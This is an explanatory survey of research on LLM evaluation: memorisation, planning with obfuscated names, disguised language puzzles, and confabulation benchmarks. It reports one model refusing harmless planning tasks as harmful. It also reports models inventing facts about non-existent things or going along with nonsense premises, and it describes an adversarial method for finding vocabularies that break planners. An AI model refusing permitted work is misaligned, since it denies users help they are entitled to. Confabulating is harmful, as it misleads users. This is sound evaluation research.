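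Reasoning models did better but still varied. Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on a version with male and female friends instead of siblings, because the original problem was by then well known. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 0.3%, although it had solved 94% of the problems in MATH-500, a much harder benchmark. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% over this version and two harder ones, and their scores varied little. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

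### Riddles without the trick

Newer models still make a related mistake with riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual explanation is that his horse is called Sunday. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed the second "Sunday" to "Monday", so nothing needs explaining. They made 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and asked nine models each question ten times. They also gave 100 people six questions each.

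The next table shows the accuracy of four models and the human participants. The last column gives the share of the original riddles that each model could complete almost word for word when given the first 40%.

| | Original riddles (%) | Altered riddles (%) | Riddles recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
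| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 | |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | |

People found the altered riddles much easier than the originals, so greater difficulty can't explain why the models did worse on them. In 91% of their mistakes on altered riddles, the models answered as if the original trick were still there. Similarly, vision models give an animal's usual number of legs even when its picture has been altered to show a different number.

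The recall test provides unusually direct evidence of memorisation. The better a model could recall a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

However, a model can evidently know the original riddle very well and still notice that the question has changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it looked for a trick in only about 3% of the altered ones.

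Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that expecting a trick is reasonable, since nearly every text that looks like a riddle has one. They answer that the models still failed to check whether this one did. The human results support this answer, because people saw the same wording and mostly answered literally. But people had no time limit, while the models had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation and had extended reasoning switched off, so they might do much better with it on.

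### Telling the causes apart

A gap between a model's average scores on the original and changed questions is weak evidence of contamination on its own, because it does not show which questions the model has memorised. The evidence is much stronger if the model can complete particular questions word for word, if it does better on those questions than on their changed versions, and if people find the changed versions no harder. The riddle study meets all three conditions. GSM1k meets the third, since people find its problems no harder than those in GSM8K. However, its problems are not matched one to one with GSM8K's, and its evidence of memorisation is about whole models rather than single questions.

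If familiar wording is misleading the model, its wrong answers should fit the original question. This effect can make a model look worse than it is, whereas contamination makes it look better, but both widen the gap between its scores on the original and altered questions. Evaluators could distinguish the two effects by also testing the model on entirely new problems of equal difficulty. A higher score on the originals than on the new problems would suggest contamination or training aimed at the benchmark, while a lower score on the altered versions than on the new problems would suggest that the familiar wording was misleading the model.

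The 2024 studies come close to this design, but their results can't simply be combined, because the prompts differed and the altered questions in *GSM-Symbolic* had larger numbers. Phi-2 lost about 6 points on GSM1k and 12 on the altered questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also lost about 6 points on GSM1k, but it scored about the same on the altered questions as on the originals.

Luck is the most likely explanation when the gap between scores on the original and changed problems is small for the number of questions, or when it changes sign with a different sample. Changing the prompt is a less clear test because it can also change how many answers the software reads correctly. Repeating each question, as Nezhurina and colleagues did, shows how much a model's answers vary by chance. But the evaluator may still have happened to choose unusual questions, and only adding more questions can fix that.

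## Can models solve problems when every familiar symbol is removed?

On planning tasks, the best model tested in 2026 does almost as well when random strings replace every name, whereas the models of 2023 failed almost completely. On puzzles about unfamiliar languages, models still do clearly worse when the problem is disguised, but researchers have tried these puzzles only on slightly older models. Both tests use obfuscation, which disguises a problem without changing its logic.

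### Three blocks and a robot hand

In a planning task, the model is given a starting situation, a goal and the permitted actions, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand stacks blocks on a table. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands next to them, and the goal is to have A on B. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can't lift a block with another on top, so it has to move C out of the way first. The table shows the four steps of the solution under three sets of names.

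| Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| unstack C from A | feast C from A | ovp3 b2n j4e |
| put down C | succumb C | zt81 b2n |
| pick up A | attack A | kq5w j4e |
| stack A on B | overcome A from B | r9mx j4e u7s |

The middle column uses the vocabulary that *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists for Mystery Blocksworld, the best-known disguise. Mystery Blocksworld also renames the facts about the blocks. In the ordinary version, the hand can pick up block A only if A is clear, A is on the table and the hand is empty. Afterwards, the hand is holding A. In the disguised version, one can "attack" A only if "province A", "planet A" and "harmony" are true. Afterwards, "pain A" is true.

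The prompt gives all the rules needed to solve the problem, written in the new vocabulary. A classical planner, a program that searches systematically through possible sequences of actions, finds the same plan in all three columns because it treats names only as labels. A person would probably be slower with the disguised versions but could solve them by keeping a list of which facts are currently true.

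### Early failures

Both disguises are part of *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tasks for testing language models. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. Without a worked example, it solved 210 tasks with ordinary names, one with misleading words and none with random strings. With a worked example in the prompt, it still solved only 26 with misleading words and 12 with random strings. Its best result with misleading words was 54, when the example described the full situation before and after every action.

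Over the next year, models improved on the ordinary tasks but hardly at all on the disguised ones. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3.1 405B solved 376 of 600 ordinary tasks but only five disguised with misleading words. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused the disguised tasks as harmful, perhaps because they are full of words like "attack" and "pain". In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, a model trained on planning tasks with ordinary names still solved no disguised tasks, and it tended to write ordinary Blocksworld actions instead of using the new vocabulary.

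The first big improvement came with o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It solved 98% of the tasks with ordinary names, 53% with misleading words and 37% with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues also switched from plain English to a formal notation for the random strings, so the last two figures don't show that random strings are harder than misleading words. With random strings, o1-preview declared 11.5% of solvable tasks impossible, which it never did with ordinary names. Even with ordinary names, it solved only 24% of a harder set in which every task needed at least 20 steps.

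### Planning by 2026

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much larger tasks. An updated version of the paper includes a model from 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks, deliveries by truck and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. For the disguised version, they replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. The models had no access to other software, and a separate program checked every plan. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

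| System | Ordinary names | Random strings | Net loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best planner when the tasks used ordinary names, and nearly matched it when those names were replaced with random strings. This is hard to reconcile with the older view that language models can plan only by recalling how people usually talk about blocks and trucks. The model's written reasoning shows that it recognised half of the domains despite the random strings, but in the other half it still solved almost as many tasks as it had with ordinary names.

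A model's score with ordinary names does not reliably predict its score with random strings. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost the same number of tasks with ordinary names, but Gemini solved 49 more with random strings. Gemini 3 Pro lost about the same share as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the loss did not shrink steadily from one generation to the next. Differences of a few tasks may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random strings than with ordinary names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same in the truck domain.

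Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote far more reasoning when the names were random. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so its performance might have dropped even less with a higher limit. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically needed only seconds per task, although Corrêa and colleagues allowed them 30 minutes.

### Are the tasks hard, or just hard to read?

A planning task can be difficult because it needs many steps or because its names are hard to interpret. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tried to separate these two causes. They measured structural difficulty by the length of the shortest plan, which does not depend on the names. They then replaced a growing share of the action and fact names in 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless ones.

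Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model that was not trained as a reasoning model, solved 27 of the 40 tasks with the original names. It solved 25 with a quarter of the names replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them. With so few tasks, small differences between these scores mean little, and the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last results overlap slightly (52% to 80%, and 26% to 55%). The tasks were the same throughout, so the drop can't be explained by plans needing more steps. The model always attempted a plan, but as more names were replaced, it wrote more actions that were malformed or that the rules did not allow at that point.

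Debnath and colleagues also found that a decades-old formula predicts the length of the shortest plan, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.93 over three domains. The formula estimates the number of steps as if no action ever undid the effect of another. However, it gives the same estimate whatever the names are, so it can't predict which tasks a model will stop solving when the names are changed. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop in performance to how easily the model can interpret the vocabulary, though odd spelling might also contribute.

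### Misleading names are worse than meaningless ones

When familiar symbols such as "+" and "−" traded meanings in a programming language, most models did worse than when the symbols were new. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) found a similar effect with words in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*. They gave models the formal rules of 35 games, such as chess and checkers, and asked for the exact position after five moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when the rules used the original names. Its score fell to 64% with random strings, 58% with placeholders such as "term1", and 52% with unrelated dictionary words such as "chair" and "forest". The loss was much greater for gpt-oss-120b, which fell from 39% to about 8% with strings or placeholders, and to 1% with dictionary words.

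All four models did worst with dictionary words. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that the words' real meanings conflict with the rules of the game. They also say that random strings work better than placeholders, because "term1" and "term2" are easy to confuse. Random strings did better for all four models when partly correct positions earned credit, but for only two when the whole position had to be right.

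The loss also grew with the number of moves. Replacing the original names with placeholders lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 9 points after one move and by 18 points after ten. A slightly higher chance of error at each step could cause this, so the larger loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model stopped following the rules.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B's accuracy on disguised Blocksworld ranged from 5% to 47%, depending on which misleading words replaced the original names. The model did worst when the new words formed a coherent story of their own, such as a court case, or suggested opposites, such as "plant" and "harvest". A model can then fall back on a sensible but wrong interpretation of the problem.

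Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small model to find names that would make a stronger model's plans fail. The small model proposed a vocabulary, and the stronger model tried to plan with it. Training rewarded the small model when the plan failed, and also for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. A solver confirmed that every task still had a solution. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, in that order.

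| Task | Ordinary names | Random words | Names from the small model before training | Names from the small model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and unlock a door | 83 / 93 | 73 / 57 | 63 / 70 | 14 / 16 |
| Go to a given object | 97 / 100 | 94 / 94 | 57 / 77 | 29 / 60 |
| Blocksworld | 89 / 92 | 56 / 44 | 55 / 72 | 33 / 40 |

These tasks are easy, and neither DeepSeek-R1 nor o4-mini was used in the training, so several models evidently share the weakness that the damaging names exploit. But the training searched for names that cause failure, so the scores are close to a worst case and are a poor guide to how often a model would fail with names chosen for ordinary reasons. DeepSeek-R1 did better with feedback. When it saw the result of each action before choosing the next, it reached the given object 92% of the time, even with the damaging names.

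Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out the ordinary meaning of each name in the second task. It recovered most of the meanings, including those in vocabularies with which it had failed the task, and it planned well when its translations replaced the names. Obadinma and Zhu see this as a gap between understanding a task and planning in it. The model could clearly infer what the rules were about, but translating the names brings back familiar words, so this doesn't show that the model could have planned without familiar words.

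All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and no one has reported results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with damaging names. Corrêa and colleagues found a small loss for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they tested it with random strings, which may well be less disruptive.

### A language puzzle in disguise

In a linguistics-olympiad puzzle, the solver has to work out the rules from translated examples, whereas a planning task states them. In one puzzle about Somali verbs, *keenay* means "I brought" and *keentay* means "she brought", so the endings seem to be *-ay* for "I" and *-tay* for "she". But "she left" is *baxday*, because *t* becomes *d* after *x* and two other consonants made in the throat. "She found" is *heshay*, because *l* and *t* merge into *sh*.

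A model that has learned Somali can answer without discovering any of this. Khouja and colleagues therefore changed the spelling, in the same way that they moved Turkish vowels in pairs to preserve vowel harmony. For the Somali puzzle, *x* may trade places only with *q* and *c*, and *l* only with *r*, *w* and *y*. Vowels trade places with vowels, while *t*, *d*, *dh* and *sh* stay as they are. One permitted set of swaps gives these forms:

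| Meaning | Somali | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| I brought / she brought | keenay / keentay | niisel / niistel |
| I left / she left | baxay / baxday | feqel / feqdel |
| I found / she found | helay / heshay | kirel / kishel |

A solver can still discover that *t* becomes *d* after *q*, and that *r* and *t* merge into *sh*. The team also replaced the language's name with "Language X" and removed hints about where people speak it.

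They applied up to six such disguises to each of 82 puzzles and tested fifteen models. The best score was about 0.59 on the original puzzles and 0.48, by GPT-5, on the disguised ones. GPT-5 solved 81% of the easiest disguised questions but less than 31% of the hardest, so the difficulty of the puzzles matters at least as much as the disguise. Extended reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the disguised puzzles from 0.30 to 0.44.

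Losses tended to be larger for widely spoken languages, with a drop of 0.59 on a Japanese puzzle and 0.57 on an Italian one. This would be expected if models had been using their knowledge of the language. The relationship was statistically clear only for the two hardest levels, perhaps because models can solve the easier puzzles by reasoning and need that knowledge less. The number of speakers is also a rough measure of how much text a model has seen. Finnish has only about five million speakers, but the drop on a Finnish puzzle was as large as on the Japanese one.

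Khouja and colleagues also tested some of the models on five puzzles from the 2025 competition before they appeared online. Disguising these puzzles lowered scores by a similar amount, so the models can't have relied only on memorised answers to past puzzles, though they could still have known the languages. Five puzzles is a small sample, but the result supports the idea that the disguise removes useful knowledge and not just leaked answers.

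In another small experiment, the team gave four models the steps for solving two of the puzzles, and the average score on the disguised versions rose from 0.66 to 0.76. Discovering the rules is therefore part of the difficulty, but the models also made mistakes when applying rules they had been given.

The evidence doesn't quite show that models have learned to plan without familiar names but can't yet do the same with languages. The best score on the language puzzles fell by about a fifth, while GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer planning tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much smaller planning loss, but it is newer than any model in the language test, and newer models might have lost less on the language puzzles too.

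### Constructed languages and random grammars

Unlike disguised Somali, constructed languages such as Esperanto and Klingon are invented, but some of them aren't new to models because people have published plenty of text in them. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve models translate between English and 21 constructed languages. Some of these languages use words from natural languages. The Interlingua for "all human beings are born free" begins *Tote le esseres human nasce libere*, which most readers of English can partly understand. In others, the inventor made up the words. The same sentence in Kotava begins *Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf*.

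Jeong and colleagues scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many letter sequences and words it shared with a reference translation. The ten freely downloadable models averaged 35.2 when translating into English from languages with borrowed words, and 14.5 from languages with invented words. A short list of possible word meanings in the prompt helped more with invented words, raising one Qwen model's score by 9.8 points, compared with 5.1 for borrowed words. Much of the models' skill at Interlingua evidently comes from knowing Italian, Spanish and English.

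The amount of training text in a language also seems to matter, at least for languages with borrowed vocabularies. Jeong and colleagues searched OLMo-2's public training data and found that the model translated these languages better the more often they appeared there. They found no such pattern for languages with invented vocabularies, but only five of the 21 languages have one, so they could easily have missed a real relationship.

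Models can learn an invented vocabulary with enough examples. A model trained on sentence pairs improved smoothly on languages with borrowed words. On Klingon and Quenya, one of Tolkien's elvish languages, it made almost no progress at first and then improved steeply. It apparently had to learn a basic vocabulary before the examples became useful.

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses symbols that have no meaning. A program generates a random grammar, and the model has to decide whether the grammar can produce a given string of symbols. In a small example, S becomes A B, A becomes C D, and B becomes E F. C, D, E and F then become t43, t51, t66 and t72, respectively. Starting from S, this grammar can produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". The real test uses 200 grammars, some with several hundred rules, and strings of up to 50 symbols. There are so many possible combinations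 that a model has almost certainly never seen the same one in training.

Guessing would score 50%. The best of the eight models, OpenAI's o3, scored 70%, while o4-mini scored 59% and GPT-4.1 scored 54%. Most models did well on small grammars with short strings, but all of them fell to about the level of guessing on the largest grammars. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

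The models also wrote more reasoning as the strings grew, but only up to a length of between four and twelve symbols, depending on the model. Beyond that they wrote less, although they were far below their token limits. The GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, switched from applying the rules to guessing from features such as the length of the string. Petty and colleagues infer that o3 and o4-mini did the same, because the length of their reasoning followed the same pattern, but OpenAI hides the full reasoning of these models.

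Giving up on the hardest problems may be reasonable. The number of operations in the standard method grows with the number of rules and the cube of the string's length. For 500 rules and a string of 50 symbols, that is about 500 × 50³, or 60 million operations, far more than any model could write out. The shift to guessing on much shorter strings is more revealing, because a careful solver could work through many of those.

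*RELIC* has no version with familiar words, so its scores can't show how much the meaningless symbols contribute to the failures. Long chains of rules may be the main problem. In the tests with altered programming languages, models mostly failed when they had to record every step of a program, even if "+" still meant addition.

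## Do models notice that the thing they are asked about does not exist?

Models often don't notice, and much depends on how the question is worded. Most express doubt when asked outright whether an invented term exists, but many of them will still describe the same term if the question assumes it exists.

This test differs from the others because the right response is to abstain, so it measures confabulation rather than problem-solving. Skill at finding a plausible answer can count against a model. In the multiple-choice exam about the Glianorex, the invented organ, models earned some of their marks by reasoning from similar real diseases. A user who asked a chatbot about the Glianorex and got the same guesses, stated as facts, would be misinformed.

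### Asking whether a thing exists, or assuming that it does

Jung and Gonen built *PhantomBench* by recombining parts of real terms and names. It contains 36,901 invented terms and 25,510 invented events, works and places. They tested 23 models, six on the full set and the others on samples of roughly a thousand items. In some questions they asked directly whether the thing exists, and in others they treated it as real and asked what it means, when it began or where it was discovered.

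Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, classified each answer as abstaining or not. An answer counted as abstaining if it expressed doubt, asked for context or pointed out a problem with the question. On a sample of 120 answers, Gemini's labels agreed with those of four human annotators at least as well as the annotators' labels agreed with one another. The confabulation rate, which Jung and Gonen call the hallucination rate, is the share of answers that did not abstain.

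The average rate for the six models on the full set was 16.2% for questions about existence and 33.4% for questions about meaning. The table shows the rates, in per cent, for some of the models on a sample of 1,060 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it begin? | Where did it begin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
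| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

At low effort, gpt-oss-20b almost always doubted a term when asked whether it existed, but when asked for a place of origin, it supplied one 73% of the time. The model could evidently doubt these terms, but usually didn't when the question presumed they were real. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which models adopted an unsupported premise when they could use it to reach an answer and ignored an equally coherent one when they couldn't.

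Presuming existence can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B did better on questions about dates and places than on questions about existence. Questions about meaning were the hardest for most of the models, and Jung and Gonen suggest that this is because many different answers sound plausible. For terms like "levamisole dermatitis", some answers counted as confabulation may also be reasonable guesses stated too confidently. A model can't infer where a term was discovered from the words in it, so an invented place is a clearer sign of confabulation.

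One of the invented events is the "Delta Air train crash". Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Qwen 3 8B replied that there was no well-documented event of that name, but then made up an incident in which a derailment near Atlanta had grounded a Delta plane. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that counted as abstentions and found false or invented claims in 17% of them, so the confabulation rate is an undercount.

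Chatbots that search the web before answering often do better, probably because the search finds nothing. But Jung and Gonen point out that search isn't always available, for example where privacy rules forbid it. Search can also mislead a model if someone has put false material online, as happened with the made-up disease bixonimania.

### Size, specialisation and reasoning

Larger models did not always do better at recognising that something was invented. When Qwen 3 models were asked where an invented event or other named thing was located, the one with 1.7 billion weights confabulated 33% of the time and the one with 14 billion only 16%, but the largest, with 32 billion, did so 43% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B described the meaning of invented terms 51% of the time, about twice as often as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

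Extra training in medicine or law had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, confabulated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral 7B, confabulated more often than the original on invented medical terms (76% against 67%), and SaulLM, a legal version, did so on invented legal terms (90% against 64%). A model trained on legal texts may have learned to write fluently about anything that sounds like law, although nobody has tested this explanation.

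Jung and Gonen also conclude that reasoning models confabulate more than others. Their evidence is weak, because they didn't compare each reasoning model with a version of itself that answers immediately. Gemma 3 12B, which does not reason before answering, did worse on every kind of question than either of the reasoning models they tested. When they raised gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to medium, its confabulation rate fell. That result needs some caution too, because it covers only finished answers, and at medium effort the model tended to run past its token limit.

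### Why invented items need real controls

These rates don't show whether a model can tell invented things from real ones, because a model can lower its rate by declining more questions of every kind. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B had the lowest rates of the six models on the full set, but they also tended to abstain more often on common real terms, so some of their success probably comes from general caution. The same may be true of the small models that beat larger ones.

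Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from the general readiness to say "no". It assumes that each item gives the model some degree of unfamiliarity, and that the model rejects everything above a certain threshold. Invented items are more unfamiliar on average, but the two kinds overlap. If unfamiliarity follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds, the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is

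d′ = z(share of invented items rejected) − z(share of real items rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, larger shares give positive numbers, and smaller shares give negative numbers. A d′ of 0 means the model rejects real and invented items equally often.

Take two imaginary models:

| | Invented items rejected | Rare real items rejected | d′ |
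|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | about 1.53 |
| Model B | 80% | 5% | about 2.49 |

For model A, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(40%) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53. B is much better at telling invented items from real ones, although a leaderboard that counted only invented items would put A first. A rejects more of the invented items because it rejects more of everything. If it rejected only 5% of the real items, it would catch only about 46% of the invented ones. B would catch almost 99% of them if it rejected real items as often as A does.

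The difference matters even more in ordinary use, where most questions concern real things. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 questions are about something invented. A would reject nine of these and 396 of the 990 questions about real things, while B would reject eight and about 50.

The value of d′ depends on the choice of real items. Almost any model can tell Norlandia from France, so the controls should be real things about as obscure as the invented ones look. If a model rejects all or none of the items of one kind, z is infinite, so evaluators have to adjust that rejection rate slightly before computing d′.

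Jung and Gonen used both kinds of control. Their common items appear at least 500 times in Dolma, the text collection they searched, and their rare ones at most 15 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and item type, abstention on invented items correlated much more strongly with abstention on rare real items (0.78) than with abstention on common ones (0.31). They conclude that invented items can stand in for rare real ones, which are hard to collect.

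This seems reasonable if the aim is to find which models make things up when they know little. But a correlation doesn't show that the rates are equal. If a model abstained 30 percentage points more often on invented items than on rare ones for every question, the correlation would be perfect even though the model distinguished the two quite well.

The result also suggests that models respond mainly to how unfamiliar a thing is. A model without web access may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar term is invented or just rare. "I don't know this term" is an honest answer in both cases, but "this term does not exist" would be false if the term is rare. *PhantomBench* counts both replies as abstentions, which is fine for invented items, but a test that also includes real items as controls should score the two replies separately.

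### Nonsense made of real terms

The items in *PhantomBench* have unfamiliar names, which may help a model detect that they are invented. *BullshitBench v2* (2026), by Peter Gostev, who publishes as petergpt, mostly uses familiar wording. Its 100 questions use professional vocabulary but make no sense. Forty are about software, and 15 each are about finance, law, medicine and physics. One is about the "fiduciary intensity" of the sections of a board resolution. Gostev used 13 techniques to write the questions, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong.

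Three language models grade each answer. An answer gets 2 points if it rejects the premise (clear pushback), 1 if it raises a problem but engages with the premise anyway (partial challenge), and 0 if it treats the question as valid (accepted nonsense). The final score is the average of the three models' grades.

Arena, a company that ranks language models, published results for 88 configurations, counting the same model at different reasoning settings separately. The rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%, the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude models took most of the top places. The best results from other developers included 78% for Qwen 3.5, 67% for Grok 4.20, and 48% each for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13%, although it is larger than Qwen 3.5. Newer models did not always score higher, as Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%, below its predecessor.

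A ranking by clear pushback alone leaves out the questions a model partly challenged. In May 2026 Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 of the questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. A reader who sees only "34%" might well assume that the model accepted the other two thirds.

More reasoning did not reliably improve scores. A critique of the benchmark on the website Ashita Orbis compares 25 pairs of results for the same model at different reasoning levels. More reasoning raised the score in eight pairs, lowered it in eleven and made no clear difference in six. Arena suggests that this is because developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the extra effort goes into building an answer rather than checking whether the question should be answered.

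The critique's alternative explanation is that the grading penalises long answers. Graders have to decide whether the answer outweighs the pushback, and reasoning made most non-Claude models' answers longer and Claude's slightly shorter. Across the pairs, scores tended to fall as answers grew, but the correlation was modest (−0.38).

One of the critique's examples seems to support Arena's explanation better. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro opened with "There is zero attributable elasticity" and received full marks. With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent", built an answer from several psychological theories and scored zero. According to the critique, the second answer shows deeper understanding, but it would have left the person who asked believing that the question made sense.

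### Does the benchmark reward bluntness?

The critique's main objection is that *BullshitBench v2* mixes up whether a model notices the nonsense with whether it refuses to go along with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term, then proposed a definition and a way to measure it. All three graders gave the response zero, the same score as a model that noticed nothing.

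This complaint about the charts is fair, since they present the share of clear pushback as a "detection rate", but it explains very little of the spread between models. The critique's search of 3,242 failing answers found phrases such as "not a real concept" in only 6%. Counting those answers as partial challenges would raise the average score out of 2 from 0.43 to 0.48 for DeepSeek's models, from 0.77 to 0.78 for OpenAI's, and from 1.35 to 1.36 for Anthropic's.

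A search for set phrases can miss a subtler warning. A much broader list, which included words like "metaphor", raised the share to about 25%. But the extra words were more common in failing answers than in good ones, so they are poor evidence that a model had noticed anything. Even with the broader list, OpenAI's average would be 0.86 and Anthropic's 1.38.

There is also a good argument for scoring only what the user is told, whatever the model has noticed. If a patient asks how to follow a treatment that doesn't exist, and the chatbot mentions in passing that the term is unusual but then gives full instructions, the patient may follow them. The critique accepts that this way of scoring is reasonable for a safety test.

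Having a Claude model as one of the three graders doesn't explain why Claude did so well, because that grader gave Claude's answers slightly lower marks than the other two did. The GPT grader gave the highest marks overall, especially to OpenAI's models.

All 100 questions are nonsense, and this lack of controls is a bigger problem than the style of refusal. A matching set of odd but sensible questions would show whether the leading models are better at recognising nonsense or just more likely to object to any odd question.

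### False assumptions deeper in a question or conversation

A question can have a false premise even when everything it names is real. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 such questions, each of which takes at least one reasoning step to recognise as false. One asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the 125 kg freestyle event at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Nemati first carried the flag in Rio in 2016, where no Iranian won that event. The answer options are three Iranian wrestlers who were Olympic champions in other events, and "I do not know".

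All six models tested did poorly. The names are all familiar, so a model can't spot the falsehood from an unfamiliar spelling and has to check the facts. But "I do not know" is the only correct option, so a model that has never heard of Nemati can choose it out of ignorance and get the same mark as one that found the false premise.

*The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025) tries to rule out ignorance by first establishing that a model knows the subject. GPT-5.1 acts as an interviewer and asks the model about a concept such as natural selection. In the first three turns, it asks for the central idea, an example and a checkable detail. In the fourth, it introduces something fictional, such as a Professor Eleanor Vance of a non-existent Zurich institute. In the fifth, it asks for more, to see whether a model that accepted the professor will invent further details about her.

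Accuracy across the nine models had 2.5 times as much variance in the fourth turn as in the first. So models that explain a concept equally well can react very differently to a falsehood about it. Baxi acknowledges that some models may have been playing along with the interviewer. The fifth turn helps to check for this, but a better check would be to vary how firmly the interviewer asserts the falsehood, or to tell the model in advance that accuracy comes first.

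The overall ranking is much less useful. Accuracy in the fourth turn has a correlation of −0.82 with the overall score, which, taken at face value, means that models that handled the fabrication more accurately tended to score lower overall. Baxi nevertheless takes this correlation as evidence that rejecting fabrications is the key to robustness. The scoring formula may be responsible for the negative correlation, because it divides by a model's accuracy on its less coherent answers. GPT-5's score of 0.53 would rise to 0.60 if that accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.83, the level of the top-ranked model, o4-mini.

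### What happens inside the model

If a model denies that a term exists and then describes where it came from, it seems to have information that it doesn't always use. Researchers have looked for that information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks these numbers into thousands of features, each tending to become active for a recognisable kind of input.

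Ferrando and colleagues (2025) used it on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Che and Li (2026) explain in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that Ferrando's team asked the model about real basketball players, films, cities and songs. The team treated a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They found one feature that is active mainly for known names and another that is active mainly for unknown ones, across all four categories.

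When Ferrando and colleagues strongly increased the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer nearly every question about an unknown name. When they increased the "known" feature, the model made up facts about a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

Anthropic's 2025 study of circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a similar arrangement, in which features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default and features for known names suppress them. The model can then confabulate when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model has no facts about it. This would fit the results of *PhantomBench*, where the invented terms consist largely of familiar parts.

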